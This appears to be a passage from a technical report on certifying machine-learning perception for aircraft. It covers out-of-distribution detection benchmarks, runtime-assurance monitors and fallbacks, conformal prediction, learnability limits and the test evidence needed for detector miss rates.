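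*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents an especially hard near-OOD set built from labelling mistakes in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. An earlier project had rechecked the collection's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. The researchers re-examined these and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which the original labellers had labelled as an electric ray.

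In one study, researchers tested eight image classifiers with 21 detectors each. The best pairing accepted 64 per cent of the unfamiliar images while rejecting 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Models that compare images with text did worse, and the best accepted 72 per cent.

The next table gives results for one of the classifiers, EVA02-L, on several sets of unfamiliar images. For each set it shows only the detector with the lowest FPR@95.

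| Unfamiliar images | Best detector | Share missed (FPR@95) |
|---|---|---|
| iNat-OOD Plants | ViM | 1.2% |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | NAC | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |

The same network can miss from about one in 80 unfamiliar images to about two in three, depending on the type of image. Four different detectors come first on these five sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues could choose the best detector after seeing the results, but a designer has to choose before the system enters service, so the figures overstate how well the designer's choice would perform.

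People had already mistaken each of the 655 images for a familiar class, so the set is harder for detectors than a random sample of unfamiliar images. Lookalikes still matter for a runway camera, because a taxiway beside a runway is a long strip of the same material pointing the same way, and pilots have landed on taxiways by mistake.

The text-comparing models did better when the researchers gave them lists of things outside the 1,000 classes, which an image could match instead. With the best automatically generated lists, they still missed 59 per cent of the unfamiliar images on average, and none missed fewer than 51 per cent. With a list of the correct names, they missed only 14 per cent. So the models' features already contained most of the information needed to reject the images, but the models also needed a list of the unfamiliar things to look for, which nobody can supply for inputs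 they have not foreseen.

A useful detector must also accept familiar objects in changed conditions if the network can still handle them. The "full-spectrum" version of OpenOOD, a widely used set of benchmarks, counts images of such objects as familiar. On this version, *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports an average FPR@95 of between 55 and 61 per cent on four networks for an earlier detector called SCALE, even though the unfamiliar images were of the supposedly easy far-OOD kind.

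A detector's success on everyday photographs is also weak evidence that it will work on other kinds of image. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on such photographs, and therefore retunes them for each benchmark. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, the ViM detector, which did best on the plant photographs, scored 2.5 out of 100 at ranking familiar images ahead of those from Cholec80, a set of videos of gallbladder operations. Another detector, MDSEns, scored 73.

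### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that these benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A monitor exists to stop wrong answers, so researchers should judge it by how many it stops. An image's unfamiliarity is only a vague proxy for whether the network will get it wrong. When the researchers brightened a set of small photographs, one network's accuracy fell by about 13 per cent, but it still got more than 80 per cent right. Researchers can easily count the network's errors on those images, even though it is hard to say whether the images were out of distribution.

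The researchers paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar ones: three with new classes; three with altered brightness, blur or resolution; and three with small changes designed to fool a network. Using two network designs for each pairing gave 54 scenarios. In each scenario, they first simulated a perfect detector that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They could do this because they knew where each image came from.

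Even a detector that perfectly identified inputs outside the training data missed some of the network's errors, because the network also made errors on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the errors, and it caught fewer in the other scenarios. It also discarded many correct answers when images were altered but still recognisable.

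The gap between detecting unfamiliar images and catching errors could be much larger in service than in these experiments. The runway network that Dario and colleagues tested got about 20 per cent of images wrong on a strict measure, even inside its domain. Suppose it processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and gets all 100 wrong. It would also make 1,980 errors on the familiar images. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would then catch 100 of the 2,080 errors, or about 5 per cent.

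The researchers then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they measured how well the monitors caught network errors or how well they spotted unfamiliar images. The method that draws boxes around training features caught the largest share of network errors, but it didn't stand out in the same way on unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor from an ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one. The researchers had also optimised the thresholds of all but one monitor for the test, so those five would probably do worse in service.

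Counting errors is the better test for a safety monitor, but researchers can count errors only on images with known answers, so a good result may not carry over to situations missing from the test. The paper partly addresses this by recommending that tests include unfamiliar images. Counting also treats all errors alike, although some are harmless and others would take the aircraft off the runway.

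### A flight test of a design-domain monitor

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested explicit checks on a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi, in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. A network looked for people, represented by mannequins, on the landing site. The design domain covered flights inside a marked area of an airfield, at altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical.

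The drone made 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images. On half the flights, the researchers deliberately broke a limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They picked 587 images at random and labelled the 684 mannequins in them.

| | All flights | Within the design domain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of reported people who were there | 74% | 96% |
| Recall: share of people present whom the network found | 51% | 87% |

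The limits clearly separated conditions in which the network worked well from conditions in which it didn't, whereas in the simulated runway test described earlier, leaving the approach cone made little difference to the error rate. This is probably because the drone's limits were chosen to account for how few pixels a person covers when seen from 80 metres up. The flight plan also made the gain larger, since on a normal day a drone would break its limits much less often and the monitor would have less to remove.

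The network still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins within the domain, and the checks can't catch these misses because every parameter was in range. A hovering drone can take many more pictures before it lands, but if the network misses someone because of their clothing or posture, it may keep missing them.

On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Altitude, speed and angle were all within limits, so checks on those parameters would have raised no alarm. A second monitor calculated four properties of each image. Three of them, brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are), were much the same with and without the tape. The fourth, the amount of sharp edges, was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 on the other flights, so a threshold between the two would have flagged every blurred image and no clear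 ones.

No detector could have done better on this test, but the test covered only one kind of blur on one flight. If the team had measured only the other three properties, they would have missed the tape. Torens and colleagues also analysed recorded images and had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so they did not test whether the drone would respond correctly to an alarm.

### Language models that should decline to answer

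A language model that advises aircraft mechanics needs to abstain too. A mechanic might ask for the tightening torque of a bolt without naming the aircraft, or refer to a part that doesn't exist. The model can produce a plausible number in either case.

Abstention is harder to recognise in text than in a camera's output. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models should not answer directly, uses a second language model to judge whether each answer is an abstention. An answer counts if it admits ignorance, expresses high uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question, but not if it takes the question at face value without enough caveats. The judge can misclassify borderline answers, and a hurried user, such as a mechanic, can misread them too. Designers could avoid the ambiguity by making the system put "no answer available" in a separate field.

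The benchmark's main finding, given in its subtitle, is that "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions", even though models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering are generally better at hard problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the models' internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable, but that the models often failed to abstain in their answers. A detector that reads the internal state might therefore catch cases that the text doesn't reveal.

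*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) found that strictly instructing models to abstain when unsure, combined with asking them to reason in steps, significantly improved their abstention. The more capable models gained more than the smaller ones. This is consistent with the later results, since step-by-step reasoning may help a model that has clear permission to abstain but encourage a model without that permission to produce an answer. Newer models have since replaced those used in all three studies, so the findings need repeating before anyone relies on them for a current system.

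### A guarantee that needs familiar inputs

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a model's output and guarantees a minimum probability that the right answer will lie inside it. Suppose engineers take one image from each of 99 test approaches, measure the error in the network's estimate of sideways position, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is four metres, they attach a margin of four metres to every later estimate. On the next approach, the true position will have at least a 90 per cent chance of being inside the margin.

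The proof is short. It assumes that the 99 test approaches and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 90. In general, for *n* test approaches and a permitted failure rate *α*, engineers choose the error *q* whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and

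$$P\big(|\,y_{\text{new}} - f(x_{\text{new}})\,| \le q\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The argument is attractive for learned components because it does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed. But the 90 per cent is an average over all approaches. If nine approaches in ten are clear and one is hazy, the margin could hold on 95 per cent of the clear approaches and only 45 per cent of the hazy ones.

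Unfamiliar inputs break the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose all 99 test approaches took place by day and the aircraft now flies at night, when the runway alignment network described earlier made much larger errors. If every error doubles, the four-metre margin holds only where the daytime error would have been two metres or less. If that is true of 60 per cent of approaches, the margin holds 60 per cent of the time, while the system continues to display it as if it held 90 per cent of the time.

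Engineers can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to test landing approaches that resemble current conditions. To do this, they need some test approaches with those conditions and must know how much more common the conditions have become. For example, they can't use this method to account for a second runway in view if no test approach had one.

The same ranking argument can set a detector's threshold. If the system rejects any image that looks less familiar than the fifth least familiar of 99 test images, it will reject a new familiar image at most 5 per cent of the time. This limits how often the system abstains needlessly, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar image, because the threshold is set without using any unfamiliar images.

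### Can a detector learn to reject anything unfamiliar?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any training method could guarantee that a system makes few mistakes both in classifying familiar inputs and in rejecting unfamiliar ones. The system is trained only on familiar examples but meets a mixture of the two in operation. The work extends theorems they published in 2022.

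Let *D* stand for one possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and *R<sub>D</sub>*(*h*) for the average loss of a decision rule *h* under it. Given *n* familiar examples *S*, a training method *A* picks a rule *A*(*S*) from a set *H* of available rules. Detection is learnable if some method satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

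for every *D* under consideration. In words, with enough data the method must get close to the best available rule, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. It doesn't have to be perfect if no available rule is.

One impossibility theorem shows that if every combination of distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable whenever there is a real choice of rules for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This is because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, an open runway and a closed one may produce the same image through haze. A system should accept that image if closed runways are rare and reject it if they are common, but its training data contain no closed runways and so can't show how common they will be.

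The second theorem removes the overlap, so no image can be both familiar and unfamiliar. Detection is still not learnable if the rules have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), if for any input at least one rule rejects it, and if the rules can accept infinitely many inputs. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves the stronger result that detection remains impossible even with no restriction on the rules, and even if the amount of data needed may differ from one *D* to another. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't determine whether a gap contains familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

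Fang and colleagues also show that detection without overlap can be learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite. This technically includes the runway camera, since digital images are finite in number, but the available rules would have to include nearly every way of sorting that enormous number of images into two groups. They also show that if only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each one, a single rule can be nearly the best both at classifying familiar inputs and at rejecting every kind of unfamiliar input that might come with that distribution.

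Garov and Chaudhuri have a result for the case where every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance *τ* from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and it rejects familiar inputs less often as the training examples fill the familiar region.

The number of examples may be enormous, though. If familiar inputs are spread evenly over a region ten times as wide as *τ* in each of 20 dimensions, covering it takes more than 10²⁰ examples. Real images cluster much more tightly, and a network's features may further separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which may be why detectors work as well as they do on plants and textures. But engineers would still have to justify a value for *τ*. From several kilometres away, the cross on a closed runway may be only a few pixels wide, so by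 most measures of distance the image is very close to one of an open runway.

The theorems show that no training method that uses only familiar inputs can be guaranteed to work against every kind of unfamiliar one. An applicant who claims a limit on missed detections must therefore say which unfamiliar inputs the limit covers, and defend that choice with evidence from outside the familiar training data. The theorems don't show that any particular detector will fail on a particular kind of image, and a detector that misses 1.2 per cent of plant photographs is consistent with all of them. They also don't apply to a team that trains its detector on examples of closed runways, because those examples are then in the data.

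## What assurance level the detector and the fallback need

No training method can guarantee that a detector will reject every kind of unfamiliar input, so it is hard to show that a learned detector meets a high assurance level. Some engineers therefore rely on a simpler part that can keep the aircraft safe without recognising unfamiliar inputs.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha and his colleagues devised the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the system most of the time because it performs better, and a simple, carefully developed controller takes over before the complex one can do harm. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its engineers wrote the normal flight control software for that aircraft, but based the backup controller on the simpler, well-understood control laws of the older 747.

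The software that switches between the controllers doesn't have to know whether a command is correct. It only has to work out whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Let *F*(*x*, *u*) be the state that results from command *u* in state *x*, and let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the aircraft safe. The software follows the rule

$$\text{carry out } u \text{ if } F(x,u) \in R, \text{ and otherwise switch to the simple controller.}$$

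If the aircraft starts in *R*, every accepted command keeps it in *R*. So when the software rejects a command, however bad, the aircraft is still in a state the simple controller can handle.

Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, and the simple controller just brakes. If the aircraft is *e* metres off the line, moving at speed *v* and veering away at angle *θ*, and the brakes slow it at a rate *a*, it can still stop in time when

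$$e + \frac{v^2}{2a}\sin\theta \le 10.$$

At 10 metres per second, with a 10-degree angle and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 25 metres to stop and moves 4.3 metres sideways. The software has to brake before the aircraft is 5.7 metres off the line. At half the speed, it can wait until 8.9 metres.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the aircraft's response is predicted. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change that response so much that the original design no longer works. In the example, if a brake fault halves the braking, the aircraft moves 8.7 metres sideways before it stops, and a switch at 5.7 metres comes too late.

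Doer/checker designs follow the same principle. The doer proposes an action, and a simpler checker blocks it if it would break a safety rule.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269, 2017) applied the idea to drones. It describes an untrusted "complex function", a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Engineers call this run-time assurance because the checks happen while the aircraft operates. The standard grew out of NASA research on small drones with several monitors, such as one for avoiding the ground and one for staying inside a permitted area. According to NASA's slides, the FAA responded, "You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy".

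The second edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for an unassured or complex function. One of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. The approach has some support among people who work on certification, since an FAA employee co-wrote *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), which explains the thinking behind the revision.

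### What the split does to the levels

ASTM requires the monitor, switch and fallback to meet whatever assurance level the safety assessment sets, so any reduction in assurance has to come from the complex function. If a catastrophe would require both a network error and a monitor failure, the aviation rules for splitting a level allow the monitor to be at level A and the network at level C. Those rules don't allow an entirely unassured network, because neither part can drop below C.

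The assurance levels of the detector and the fallback can be lowered less than the network's. Suppose analysts treat strange images inside the design domain as certain to occur, like other conditions the aircraft is designed to handle, and assume that the network will get them wrong. If the detector misses one at 30 feet, the aircraft can crash without any other failure. The detector then needs level A on its own, whatever the network's level.

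At 30 feet, the fallback also needs level A. The designers intended the system to abstain on a strange image, so if the fallback then fails, it is the only part that has failed. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic would also require a second fallback, but there may not be time to use one.

If the pilots instead land by hand from 200 feet, as suggested earlier, and the worst remaining failure condition is major, level C is enough for the detector and the fallback.

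### A taxiing aircraft with several monitors

Engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace built a demonstration of run-time assurance for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a neural network estimates the centreline's position from camera images. The monitors must keep the aircraft on the paved surface without stopping it unnecessarily on a runway.

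| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity to find the distance from the centreline | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line using conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration | If GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
| Confidence | Tests whether the image resembles the training data | To allow a return to normal after the system has slowed or stopped the aircraft |

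The software selects whichever of the first three monitors has the most reliable estimate. It compares the aircraft's position with set limits and predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked. It then commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the code that selects the monitor and the command, along with a proof that the code is correct.

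To test the monitors, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These runs show that the design can cope with a bad network, but they are too few to show how often the monitors would miss an error.

The confidence monitor is a variational autoencoder, a type of reconstruction detector. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), quotes the Collins team's explanation that the monitor is "not a trusted component and is therefore not used to enforce system safety". Confusingly, the report also lists it among the monitors that can stop the aircraft, whereas Cofer says it is used only to allow a return to normal.

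Cofer's version fits the quotation better. An autoencoder is also a learned component, so it raises the same doubts as the network. If it wrongly accepts a strange image after a halt, the aircraft starts moving again, but the other monitors can still stop it. If it wrongly rejects a familiar image, the aircraft waits longer than it needs to. Neither mistake should take the aircraft off the runway while the other monitors work, so the autoencoder can have a low assurance level.

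### The objections from EASA and Daedalean

Cima and colleagues completed their project in May 2021, so they were criticising the 2017 edition of F3269, which EASA did not recognise as an acceptable means of compliance. They agree that run-time assurance can be a valid solution where it is possible, but doubt that it is possible in general.

They suggest that finding a safe way to recover may be the hardest part of the operation. A fairly simple system can brake a taxiing aircraft to a standstill, but a runway may not be a safe place to stop. Airlines and controllers at the airport may also object if aircraft keep stopping.

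Recognising danger can be just as hard. A monitor that warns of another aircraft on the runway has to find that aircraft in the camera image, which is the sort of task that led designers to choose a neural network. Cima and colleagues argue that if the monitor has to be that complex, engineers would probably get a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the main function.

Handing control to the fallback can cause interactions that are hard to analyse and may leave the whole system less safe. Run-time assurance has been compared to the arrangements that failed at the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear plants. The comparison is loose, but operators disabled or overrode protective equipment in both accidents, so analysts need to consider how people will interact with a monitor.

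Finally, even a perfect monitor only reports the network's failures and doesn't make them less frequent. How much this objection matters depends on how serious it is to lose the function. Cima and colleagues grade failures of a camera system that detects other aircraft, first when it advises a pilot and then when it is on an aircraft that flies itself.

| What happens | System advises a pilot | Aircraft flies itself |
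|---|---|---|
| Alerts stop, with a warning | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if a collision threatens |
| Alerts stop, without a warning | Major, or hazardous if a collision threatens | Hazardous, or catastrophic if a collision threatens |
| Wrong detections, with a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong detections, without a warning | Major, or hazardous if a collision threatens | Catastrophic |

If a monitor caught every failure, the rows with no warning would no longer apply. With a pilot, the worst remaining grade would be minor, so the network's level could drop from B to D. On the aircraft that flies itself, the worst would still be hazardous, and the level would drop only from A to B. That saves little work, since the two levels have nearly the same software objectives. To lower the level further, designers would need a fallback that can detect other aircraft without the network.

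Even a perfect monitor would not always lower the assurance level a system needs. In Paul and colleagues' runway alignment system, losing the networks' combined output is catastrophic, as is an error in it, so a monitor that turned every error into a loss of output would leave the system at level A.

Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, the tracking software and the out-of-distribution detector should jointly have a high assurance level, and that adding a system to bound their behaviour can't lower the level they need. They recommend keeping the learned part as small as possible. In their design, the network only processes single images, and conventional software deals with changes over time. They treat the detector as an essential safety monitor that needs the same sort of statistical analysis as the network. Daedalean kept the worked example of the levels confidential, so outsiders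 can't check what "high" means for each part.

They argue in part that learning assurance already bounds the network's behaviour. But that bound is on the average error over the expected inputs, and a network with a small average error can still be badly wrong on one approach. A Simplex switch, if engineers can build it, gives a much stronger kind of bound because it limits the effect of every command. Cima and colleagues leave open whether future work could find a way to give some credit for such a switch.

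### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, whereas the argument for putting the complexity into the main function relies on the two being about equally hard. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a neural network plans a route around another aircraft. A monitor predicts both aircraft's paths and measures whether they stay far enough apart, which it can do without being able to plan a good route itself. If they don't, it selects a route from a conventional backup planner. The engineers included a deliberately defective network in their tests.

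The monitor needs the other aircraft's position. In the demonstration, that aircraft broadcast its position by radio. Daedalean's system is meant to detect aircraft that may not broadcast their position, so its monitor would have to find them in the image. Both sides therefore have a good case for their own example. Run-time assurance suits the control of an aircraft whose surroundings are already known, but it is much harder to use for the perception needed to detect those surroundings.

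Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They consider simplicity a key characteristic of a monitor because it makes high reliability possible. A factory robot's monitor can be simple, since it only has to compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. They warn that when perception itself is in doubt, a rule based on raw sensor readings may be too cautious to be useful or impossible to run in time. Cofer acknowledged the problem in 2020, when he asked whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

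*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of CPS* (2021) partly answers the objection about recovery by removing the need to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. On each cycle, the fallback plans what to do after the complex controller's next command. The software checks the command and the plan together. If they are safe, it carries out the command and stores the plan. If they aren't, it follows the last plan that passed the check. In tests with neural networks steering groups of F-16 fighters, the networks alone caused a collision, but with the checks the aircraft avoided each other by flying in a roundabout-like pattern.

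Designers can use a complex fallback without giving it a high assurance level if software checks its plans. The checking software then needs the high assurance level, and it still needs an accurate position for every aircraft. A fallback that never finds a safe plan is useless, even if the software correctly rejects all its plans.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus and colleagues, 2020) trains the switch by trial and error, and in experiments the trained switch consistently did better than one that engineers had designed by hand. But training the switch can defeat its purpose, because it puts another learned component in the position that most needs a high assurance level.

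Other researchers use monitoring to supplement the evidence about the network, not replace it. He and Schumann, who work on a centreline-tracking network at NASA's Ames Research Center, combine a monitoring architecture with an analysis meant to help meet EASA's assurance objectives. Their approach is closer to Cima and colleagues' position than to treating the network as an unassured function, because the network must still meet its own objectives.

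### When the monitor shares the network's mistakes

A monitor is useful only if it works when the network fails. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) lists design principles that large industrial companies drew up together, including that a monitor must not share a dangerous failure mode with the function it monitors.

Suppose a fraction *β* of the network's errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor, and the monitor misses a fraction *m* of the other errors. The share of all errors that it misses is

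$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,m.$$

If *β* is 10 per cent and *m* is 1 per cent, the monitor misses 10.9 per cent of the errors. Cutting *m*, its miss rate on errors without a shared cause, to a tenth only reduces this to 10.1 per cent. Removing shared causes would help far more, and their number depends largely on what the monitor checks.

### Checking against another sensor

GPS and a camera mostly fail for different physical reasons, such as jamming for GPS and glare or faded paint for the camera. A GPS monitor can also be cruder than the network, since it may only have to show that the aircraft is within 10 metres of the centreline, while the network steers it to within 1 metre. Engineers can write such a monitor as conventional software and develop it to the strictest assurance level.

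The sensors can still share errors through the software that connects them. In Cofer's taxiing system, the GPS monitor accumulates error as it adds velocities together, so the system resets the monitor's position using the computer vision estimate. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate from the other two. If the vision software followed an old painted line beside the real one, its error could spread to both other monitors. All three would then give the same wrong position, unless the designers had made the system reject implausible resets.

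If an airline installs a landing camera so that aircraft can land when GPS is jammed, a monitor that relies on GPS will stop working in those conditions. The radio beams could replace GPS, but only at runways that have them. At other runways, the camera may have no second sensor to check it.

### Checking against conventional software

The computer vision monitor in the taxiing system uses conventional software, so a gap in the network's training data wouldn't affect it directly. But the monitor also relies on camera images, so low sun or worn paint could mislead both it and the network. Engineers can therefore claim independence only for the two programs, not for their inputs.

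Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check the network's output against the known shape of the runway. They adapted the method from satellite navigation, where receivers use extra satellites to find a signal that doesn't fit the others. Their network reports where each runway corner lies in the image, with a standard deviation *σ* for each coordinate. Conventional software finds the aircraft position and attitude that fit the corners best, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the remaining difference in coordinate *i*, the test is based on

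$$T = \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

Four corners have eight coordinates. The aircraft's position and attitude account for six, leaving two for the check. If the network's standard deviations are right, *T* should exceed 13.8 for only about one image in a thousand, so a much higher value suggests that the corners are wrong. The researchers added this check because the network may give badly wrong outputs with high confidence on unfamiliar images. They report that it can reject faulty outputs on images from the LARD collection.

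The check handles overconfidence well because a small *σ* makes *T* larger, but a *σ* that is ten times too large makes *T* a hundred times smaller. The check also can't detect an error that leaves the shape intact. If the network finds the corners of a parallel runway with the same length and width, they will fit perfectly, and the software will calculate a position relative to the wrong runway.

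Conventional software can also check image quality. Kaakai and Raffi describe simple rules for brightness and blur that monitor a network for inspecting welds at a Renault plant. They set the limits by testing where the network's performance dropped. LNE, an independent French testing laboratory, tried the rules on 11,000 images. The rules caught between 90 and 100 per cent of the seriously degraded images, depending on the fault, but between 21 and 32 per cent of the alarms were false. The rules share little with the network except the camera, and inspectors can read every line of them, but they cannot detect when a sharp, well-lit image shows something new to the network.

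### Checking familiarity

A detector that scores how familiar an input is often has more in common with the network than other detectors do. If it uses the network's own features, it may miss anything those features leave out, such as the cross on a closed runway. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, which are part of the model, from external ones. They count some monitors that analyse the model's internal representation as external, so an external detector isn't necessarily independent in the sense certification requires.

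A detector with its own network avoids this problem but may still be trained on the same images. That isn't always a weakness, since the detector is meant to flag inputs that differ from those images. If the training set has no snow, neither network has been trained to handle it, but a snowy image may differ enough from the training images for the detector to reject it.

Errors in the training data are more dangerous than gaps. If the set includes 50 closed runways labelled as ordinary ones, the network learns to guide aircraft towards them, and the detector learns to treat them as familiar. The detector also misses the network's errors on other familiar images.

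Training data specify much of a learned component's behavior, as written requirements do for other software. Two networks that learn from the same images are therefore like two programs written from the same requirements. In that case, ARP4754 lets engineers lower the assurance level for the programs but not for the requirements. A natural extension would let engineers lower the level for training the network and the detector, but require them to choose and check the images to the full level. ARP4754 doesn't set out such a rule for training data, and an assessor might reasonably want stronger evidence that the two networks don't fail together.

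Training the detector on different images helps only if their gaps and errors differ from those of the first set. A second set from other single-runway airports would still contain no parallel runways. It would be better to add images of closed and parallel runways to the detector's training data, or to use a different sensor, such as an infrared camera.

The taxiing system's engineers could give its familiarity detector a minor role because other monitors kept the aircraft on the runway. If a landing camera has no other monitor, its detector has to prevent the crash at 30 feet and so needs level A. Cofer supported run-time assurance, but in 2023 he expected complex vision networks to remain a challenge at the highest assurance levels. A learned detector that processes the same images is likely to face the same difficulty.

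## How much evidence a failure rate needs

Even a detector developed to the strictest assurance level may miss too many unfamiliar images. Analysts need evidence of its miss rate to check whether it meets a probability limit.

### From a limit to a miss rate

The runway camera shows how small the miss rate may have to be. These figures are illustrative. Suppose an aircraft meets an unfamiliar input once in 1,000 flight hours, and the network makes a dangerous error on half of these inputs. Analysts grade the resulting wrong guidance as hazardous, so it may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour. If the detector misses a fraction *m* of the unfamiliar inputs, dangerous errors get through at an hourly rate of

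$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} \times m = 5 \times 10^{-4}\, m.$$

To meet the limit, the detector can miss at most 2 unfamiliar inputs in 10,000. A detector that misses 5 per cent lets through 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per hour, which is 250 times the limit. The best detector on plant photographs missed 1.2 per cent, and one that did as well on runways would still let through 60 times the limit.

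Designers can also reduce the other factors. If they restrict the camera to surveyed airports, unfamiliar inputs might fall to one in 10,000 hours. A second sensor might catch 99 per cent of the dangerous errors that the detector misses. With both changes, the detector could be allowed to miss one unfamiliar input in five. But engineers would need evidence for the new encounter rate and for the second sensor's 99 per cent catch rate. That catch rate has to hold for the specific errors that the detector misses.

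### The rule of three

Suppose engineers test the detector on *n* independent encounters with unfamiliar inputs and it catches them all. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability of this result is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95 per cent confidence, they need enough encounters to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

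The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is about −*m*. To show a miss rate of at most 2 in 10,000, the engineers need about 15,000 encounters without a miss. If the detector misses once, they need about 24,000 encounters in total.

The 95 per cent means that a detector worse than the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular detector meets the limit.

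Good detectors can also fail the test. One that misses 1 input in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a miss. It would have to miss no more than about 1 in 140,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of passing.

In ordinary flying, 15,000 encounters would take 15 million hours, or five years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. This assumes that the detector catches dangerous inputs as reliably as harmless ones. If it doesn't, the engineers can count only the dangerous half of the encounters, and they need 30 million hours.

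The camera could collect this evidence in shadow mode, processing real images while nothing on the aircraft uses its output. A detector raises no alarm when it wrongly accepts an image, so to find these misses engineers would need another record, such as the radio guidance, that shows the position was wrong.

Checking whether an alarm was justified can be just as hard once the system is in use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on their model of the other road users.

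### Nobody can sample future surprises

At a tenth of a second per image, a computer could test 15,000 images in 25 minutes. It is harder to get 15,000 images that represent the surprises aircraft will meet in service, in roughly the right proportions. Engineers can add fog, blur and noise to ordinary images, but the altered images represent only the surprises they have thought of.

Suppose the test covers kinds of surprise that make up 99 per cent of those in service, and the detector catches all of these but misses the remaining 1 per cent. Its test record is perfect, but its miss rate in service is 50 times the permitted rate. A detector that misses everything the test left out can meet the permitted rate only if the test covers at least 99.98 per cent of future surprises, and nobody can measure that share in advance.

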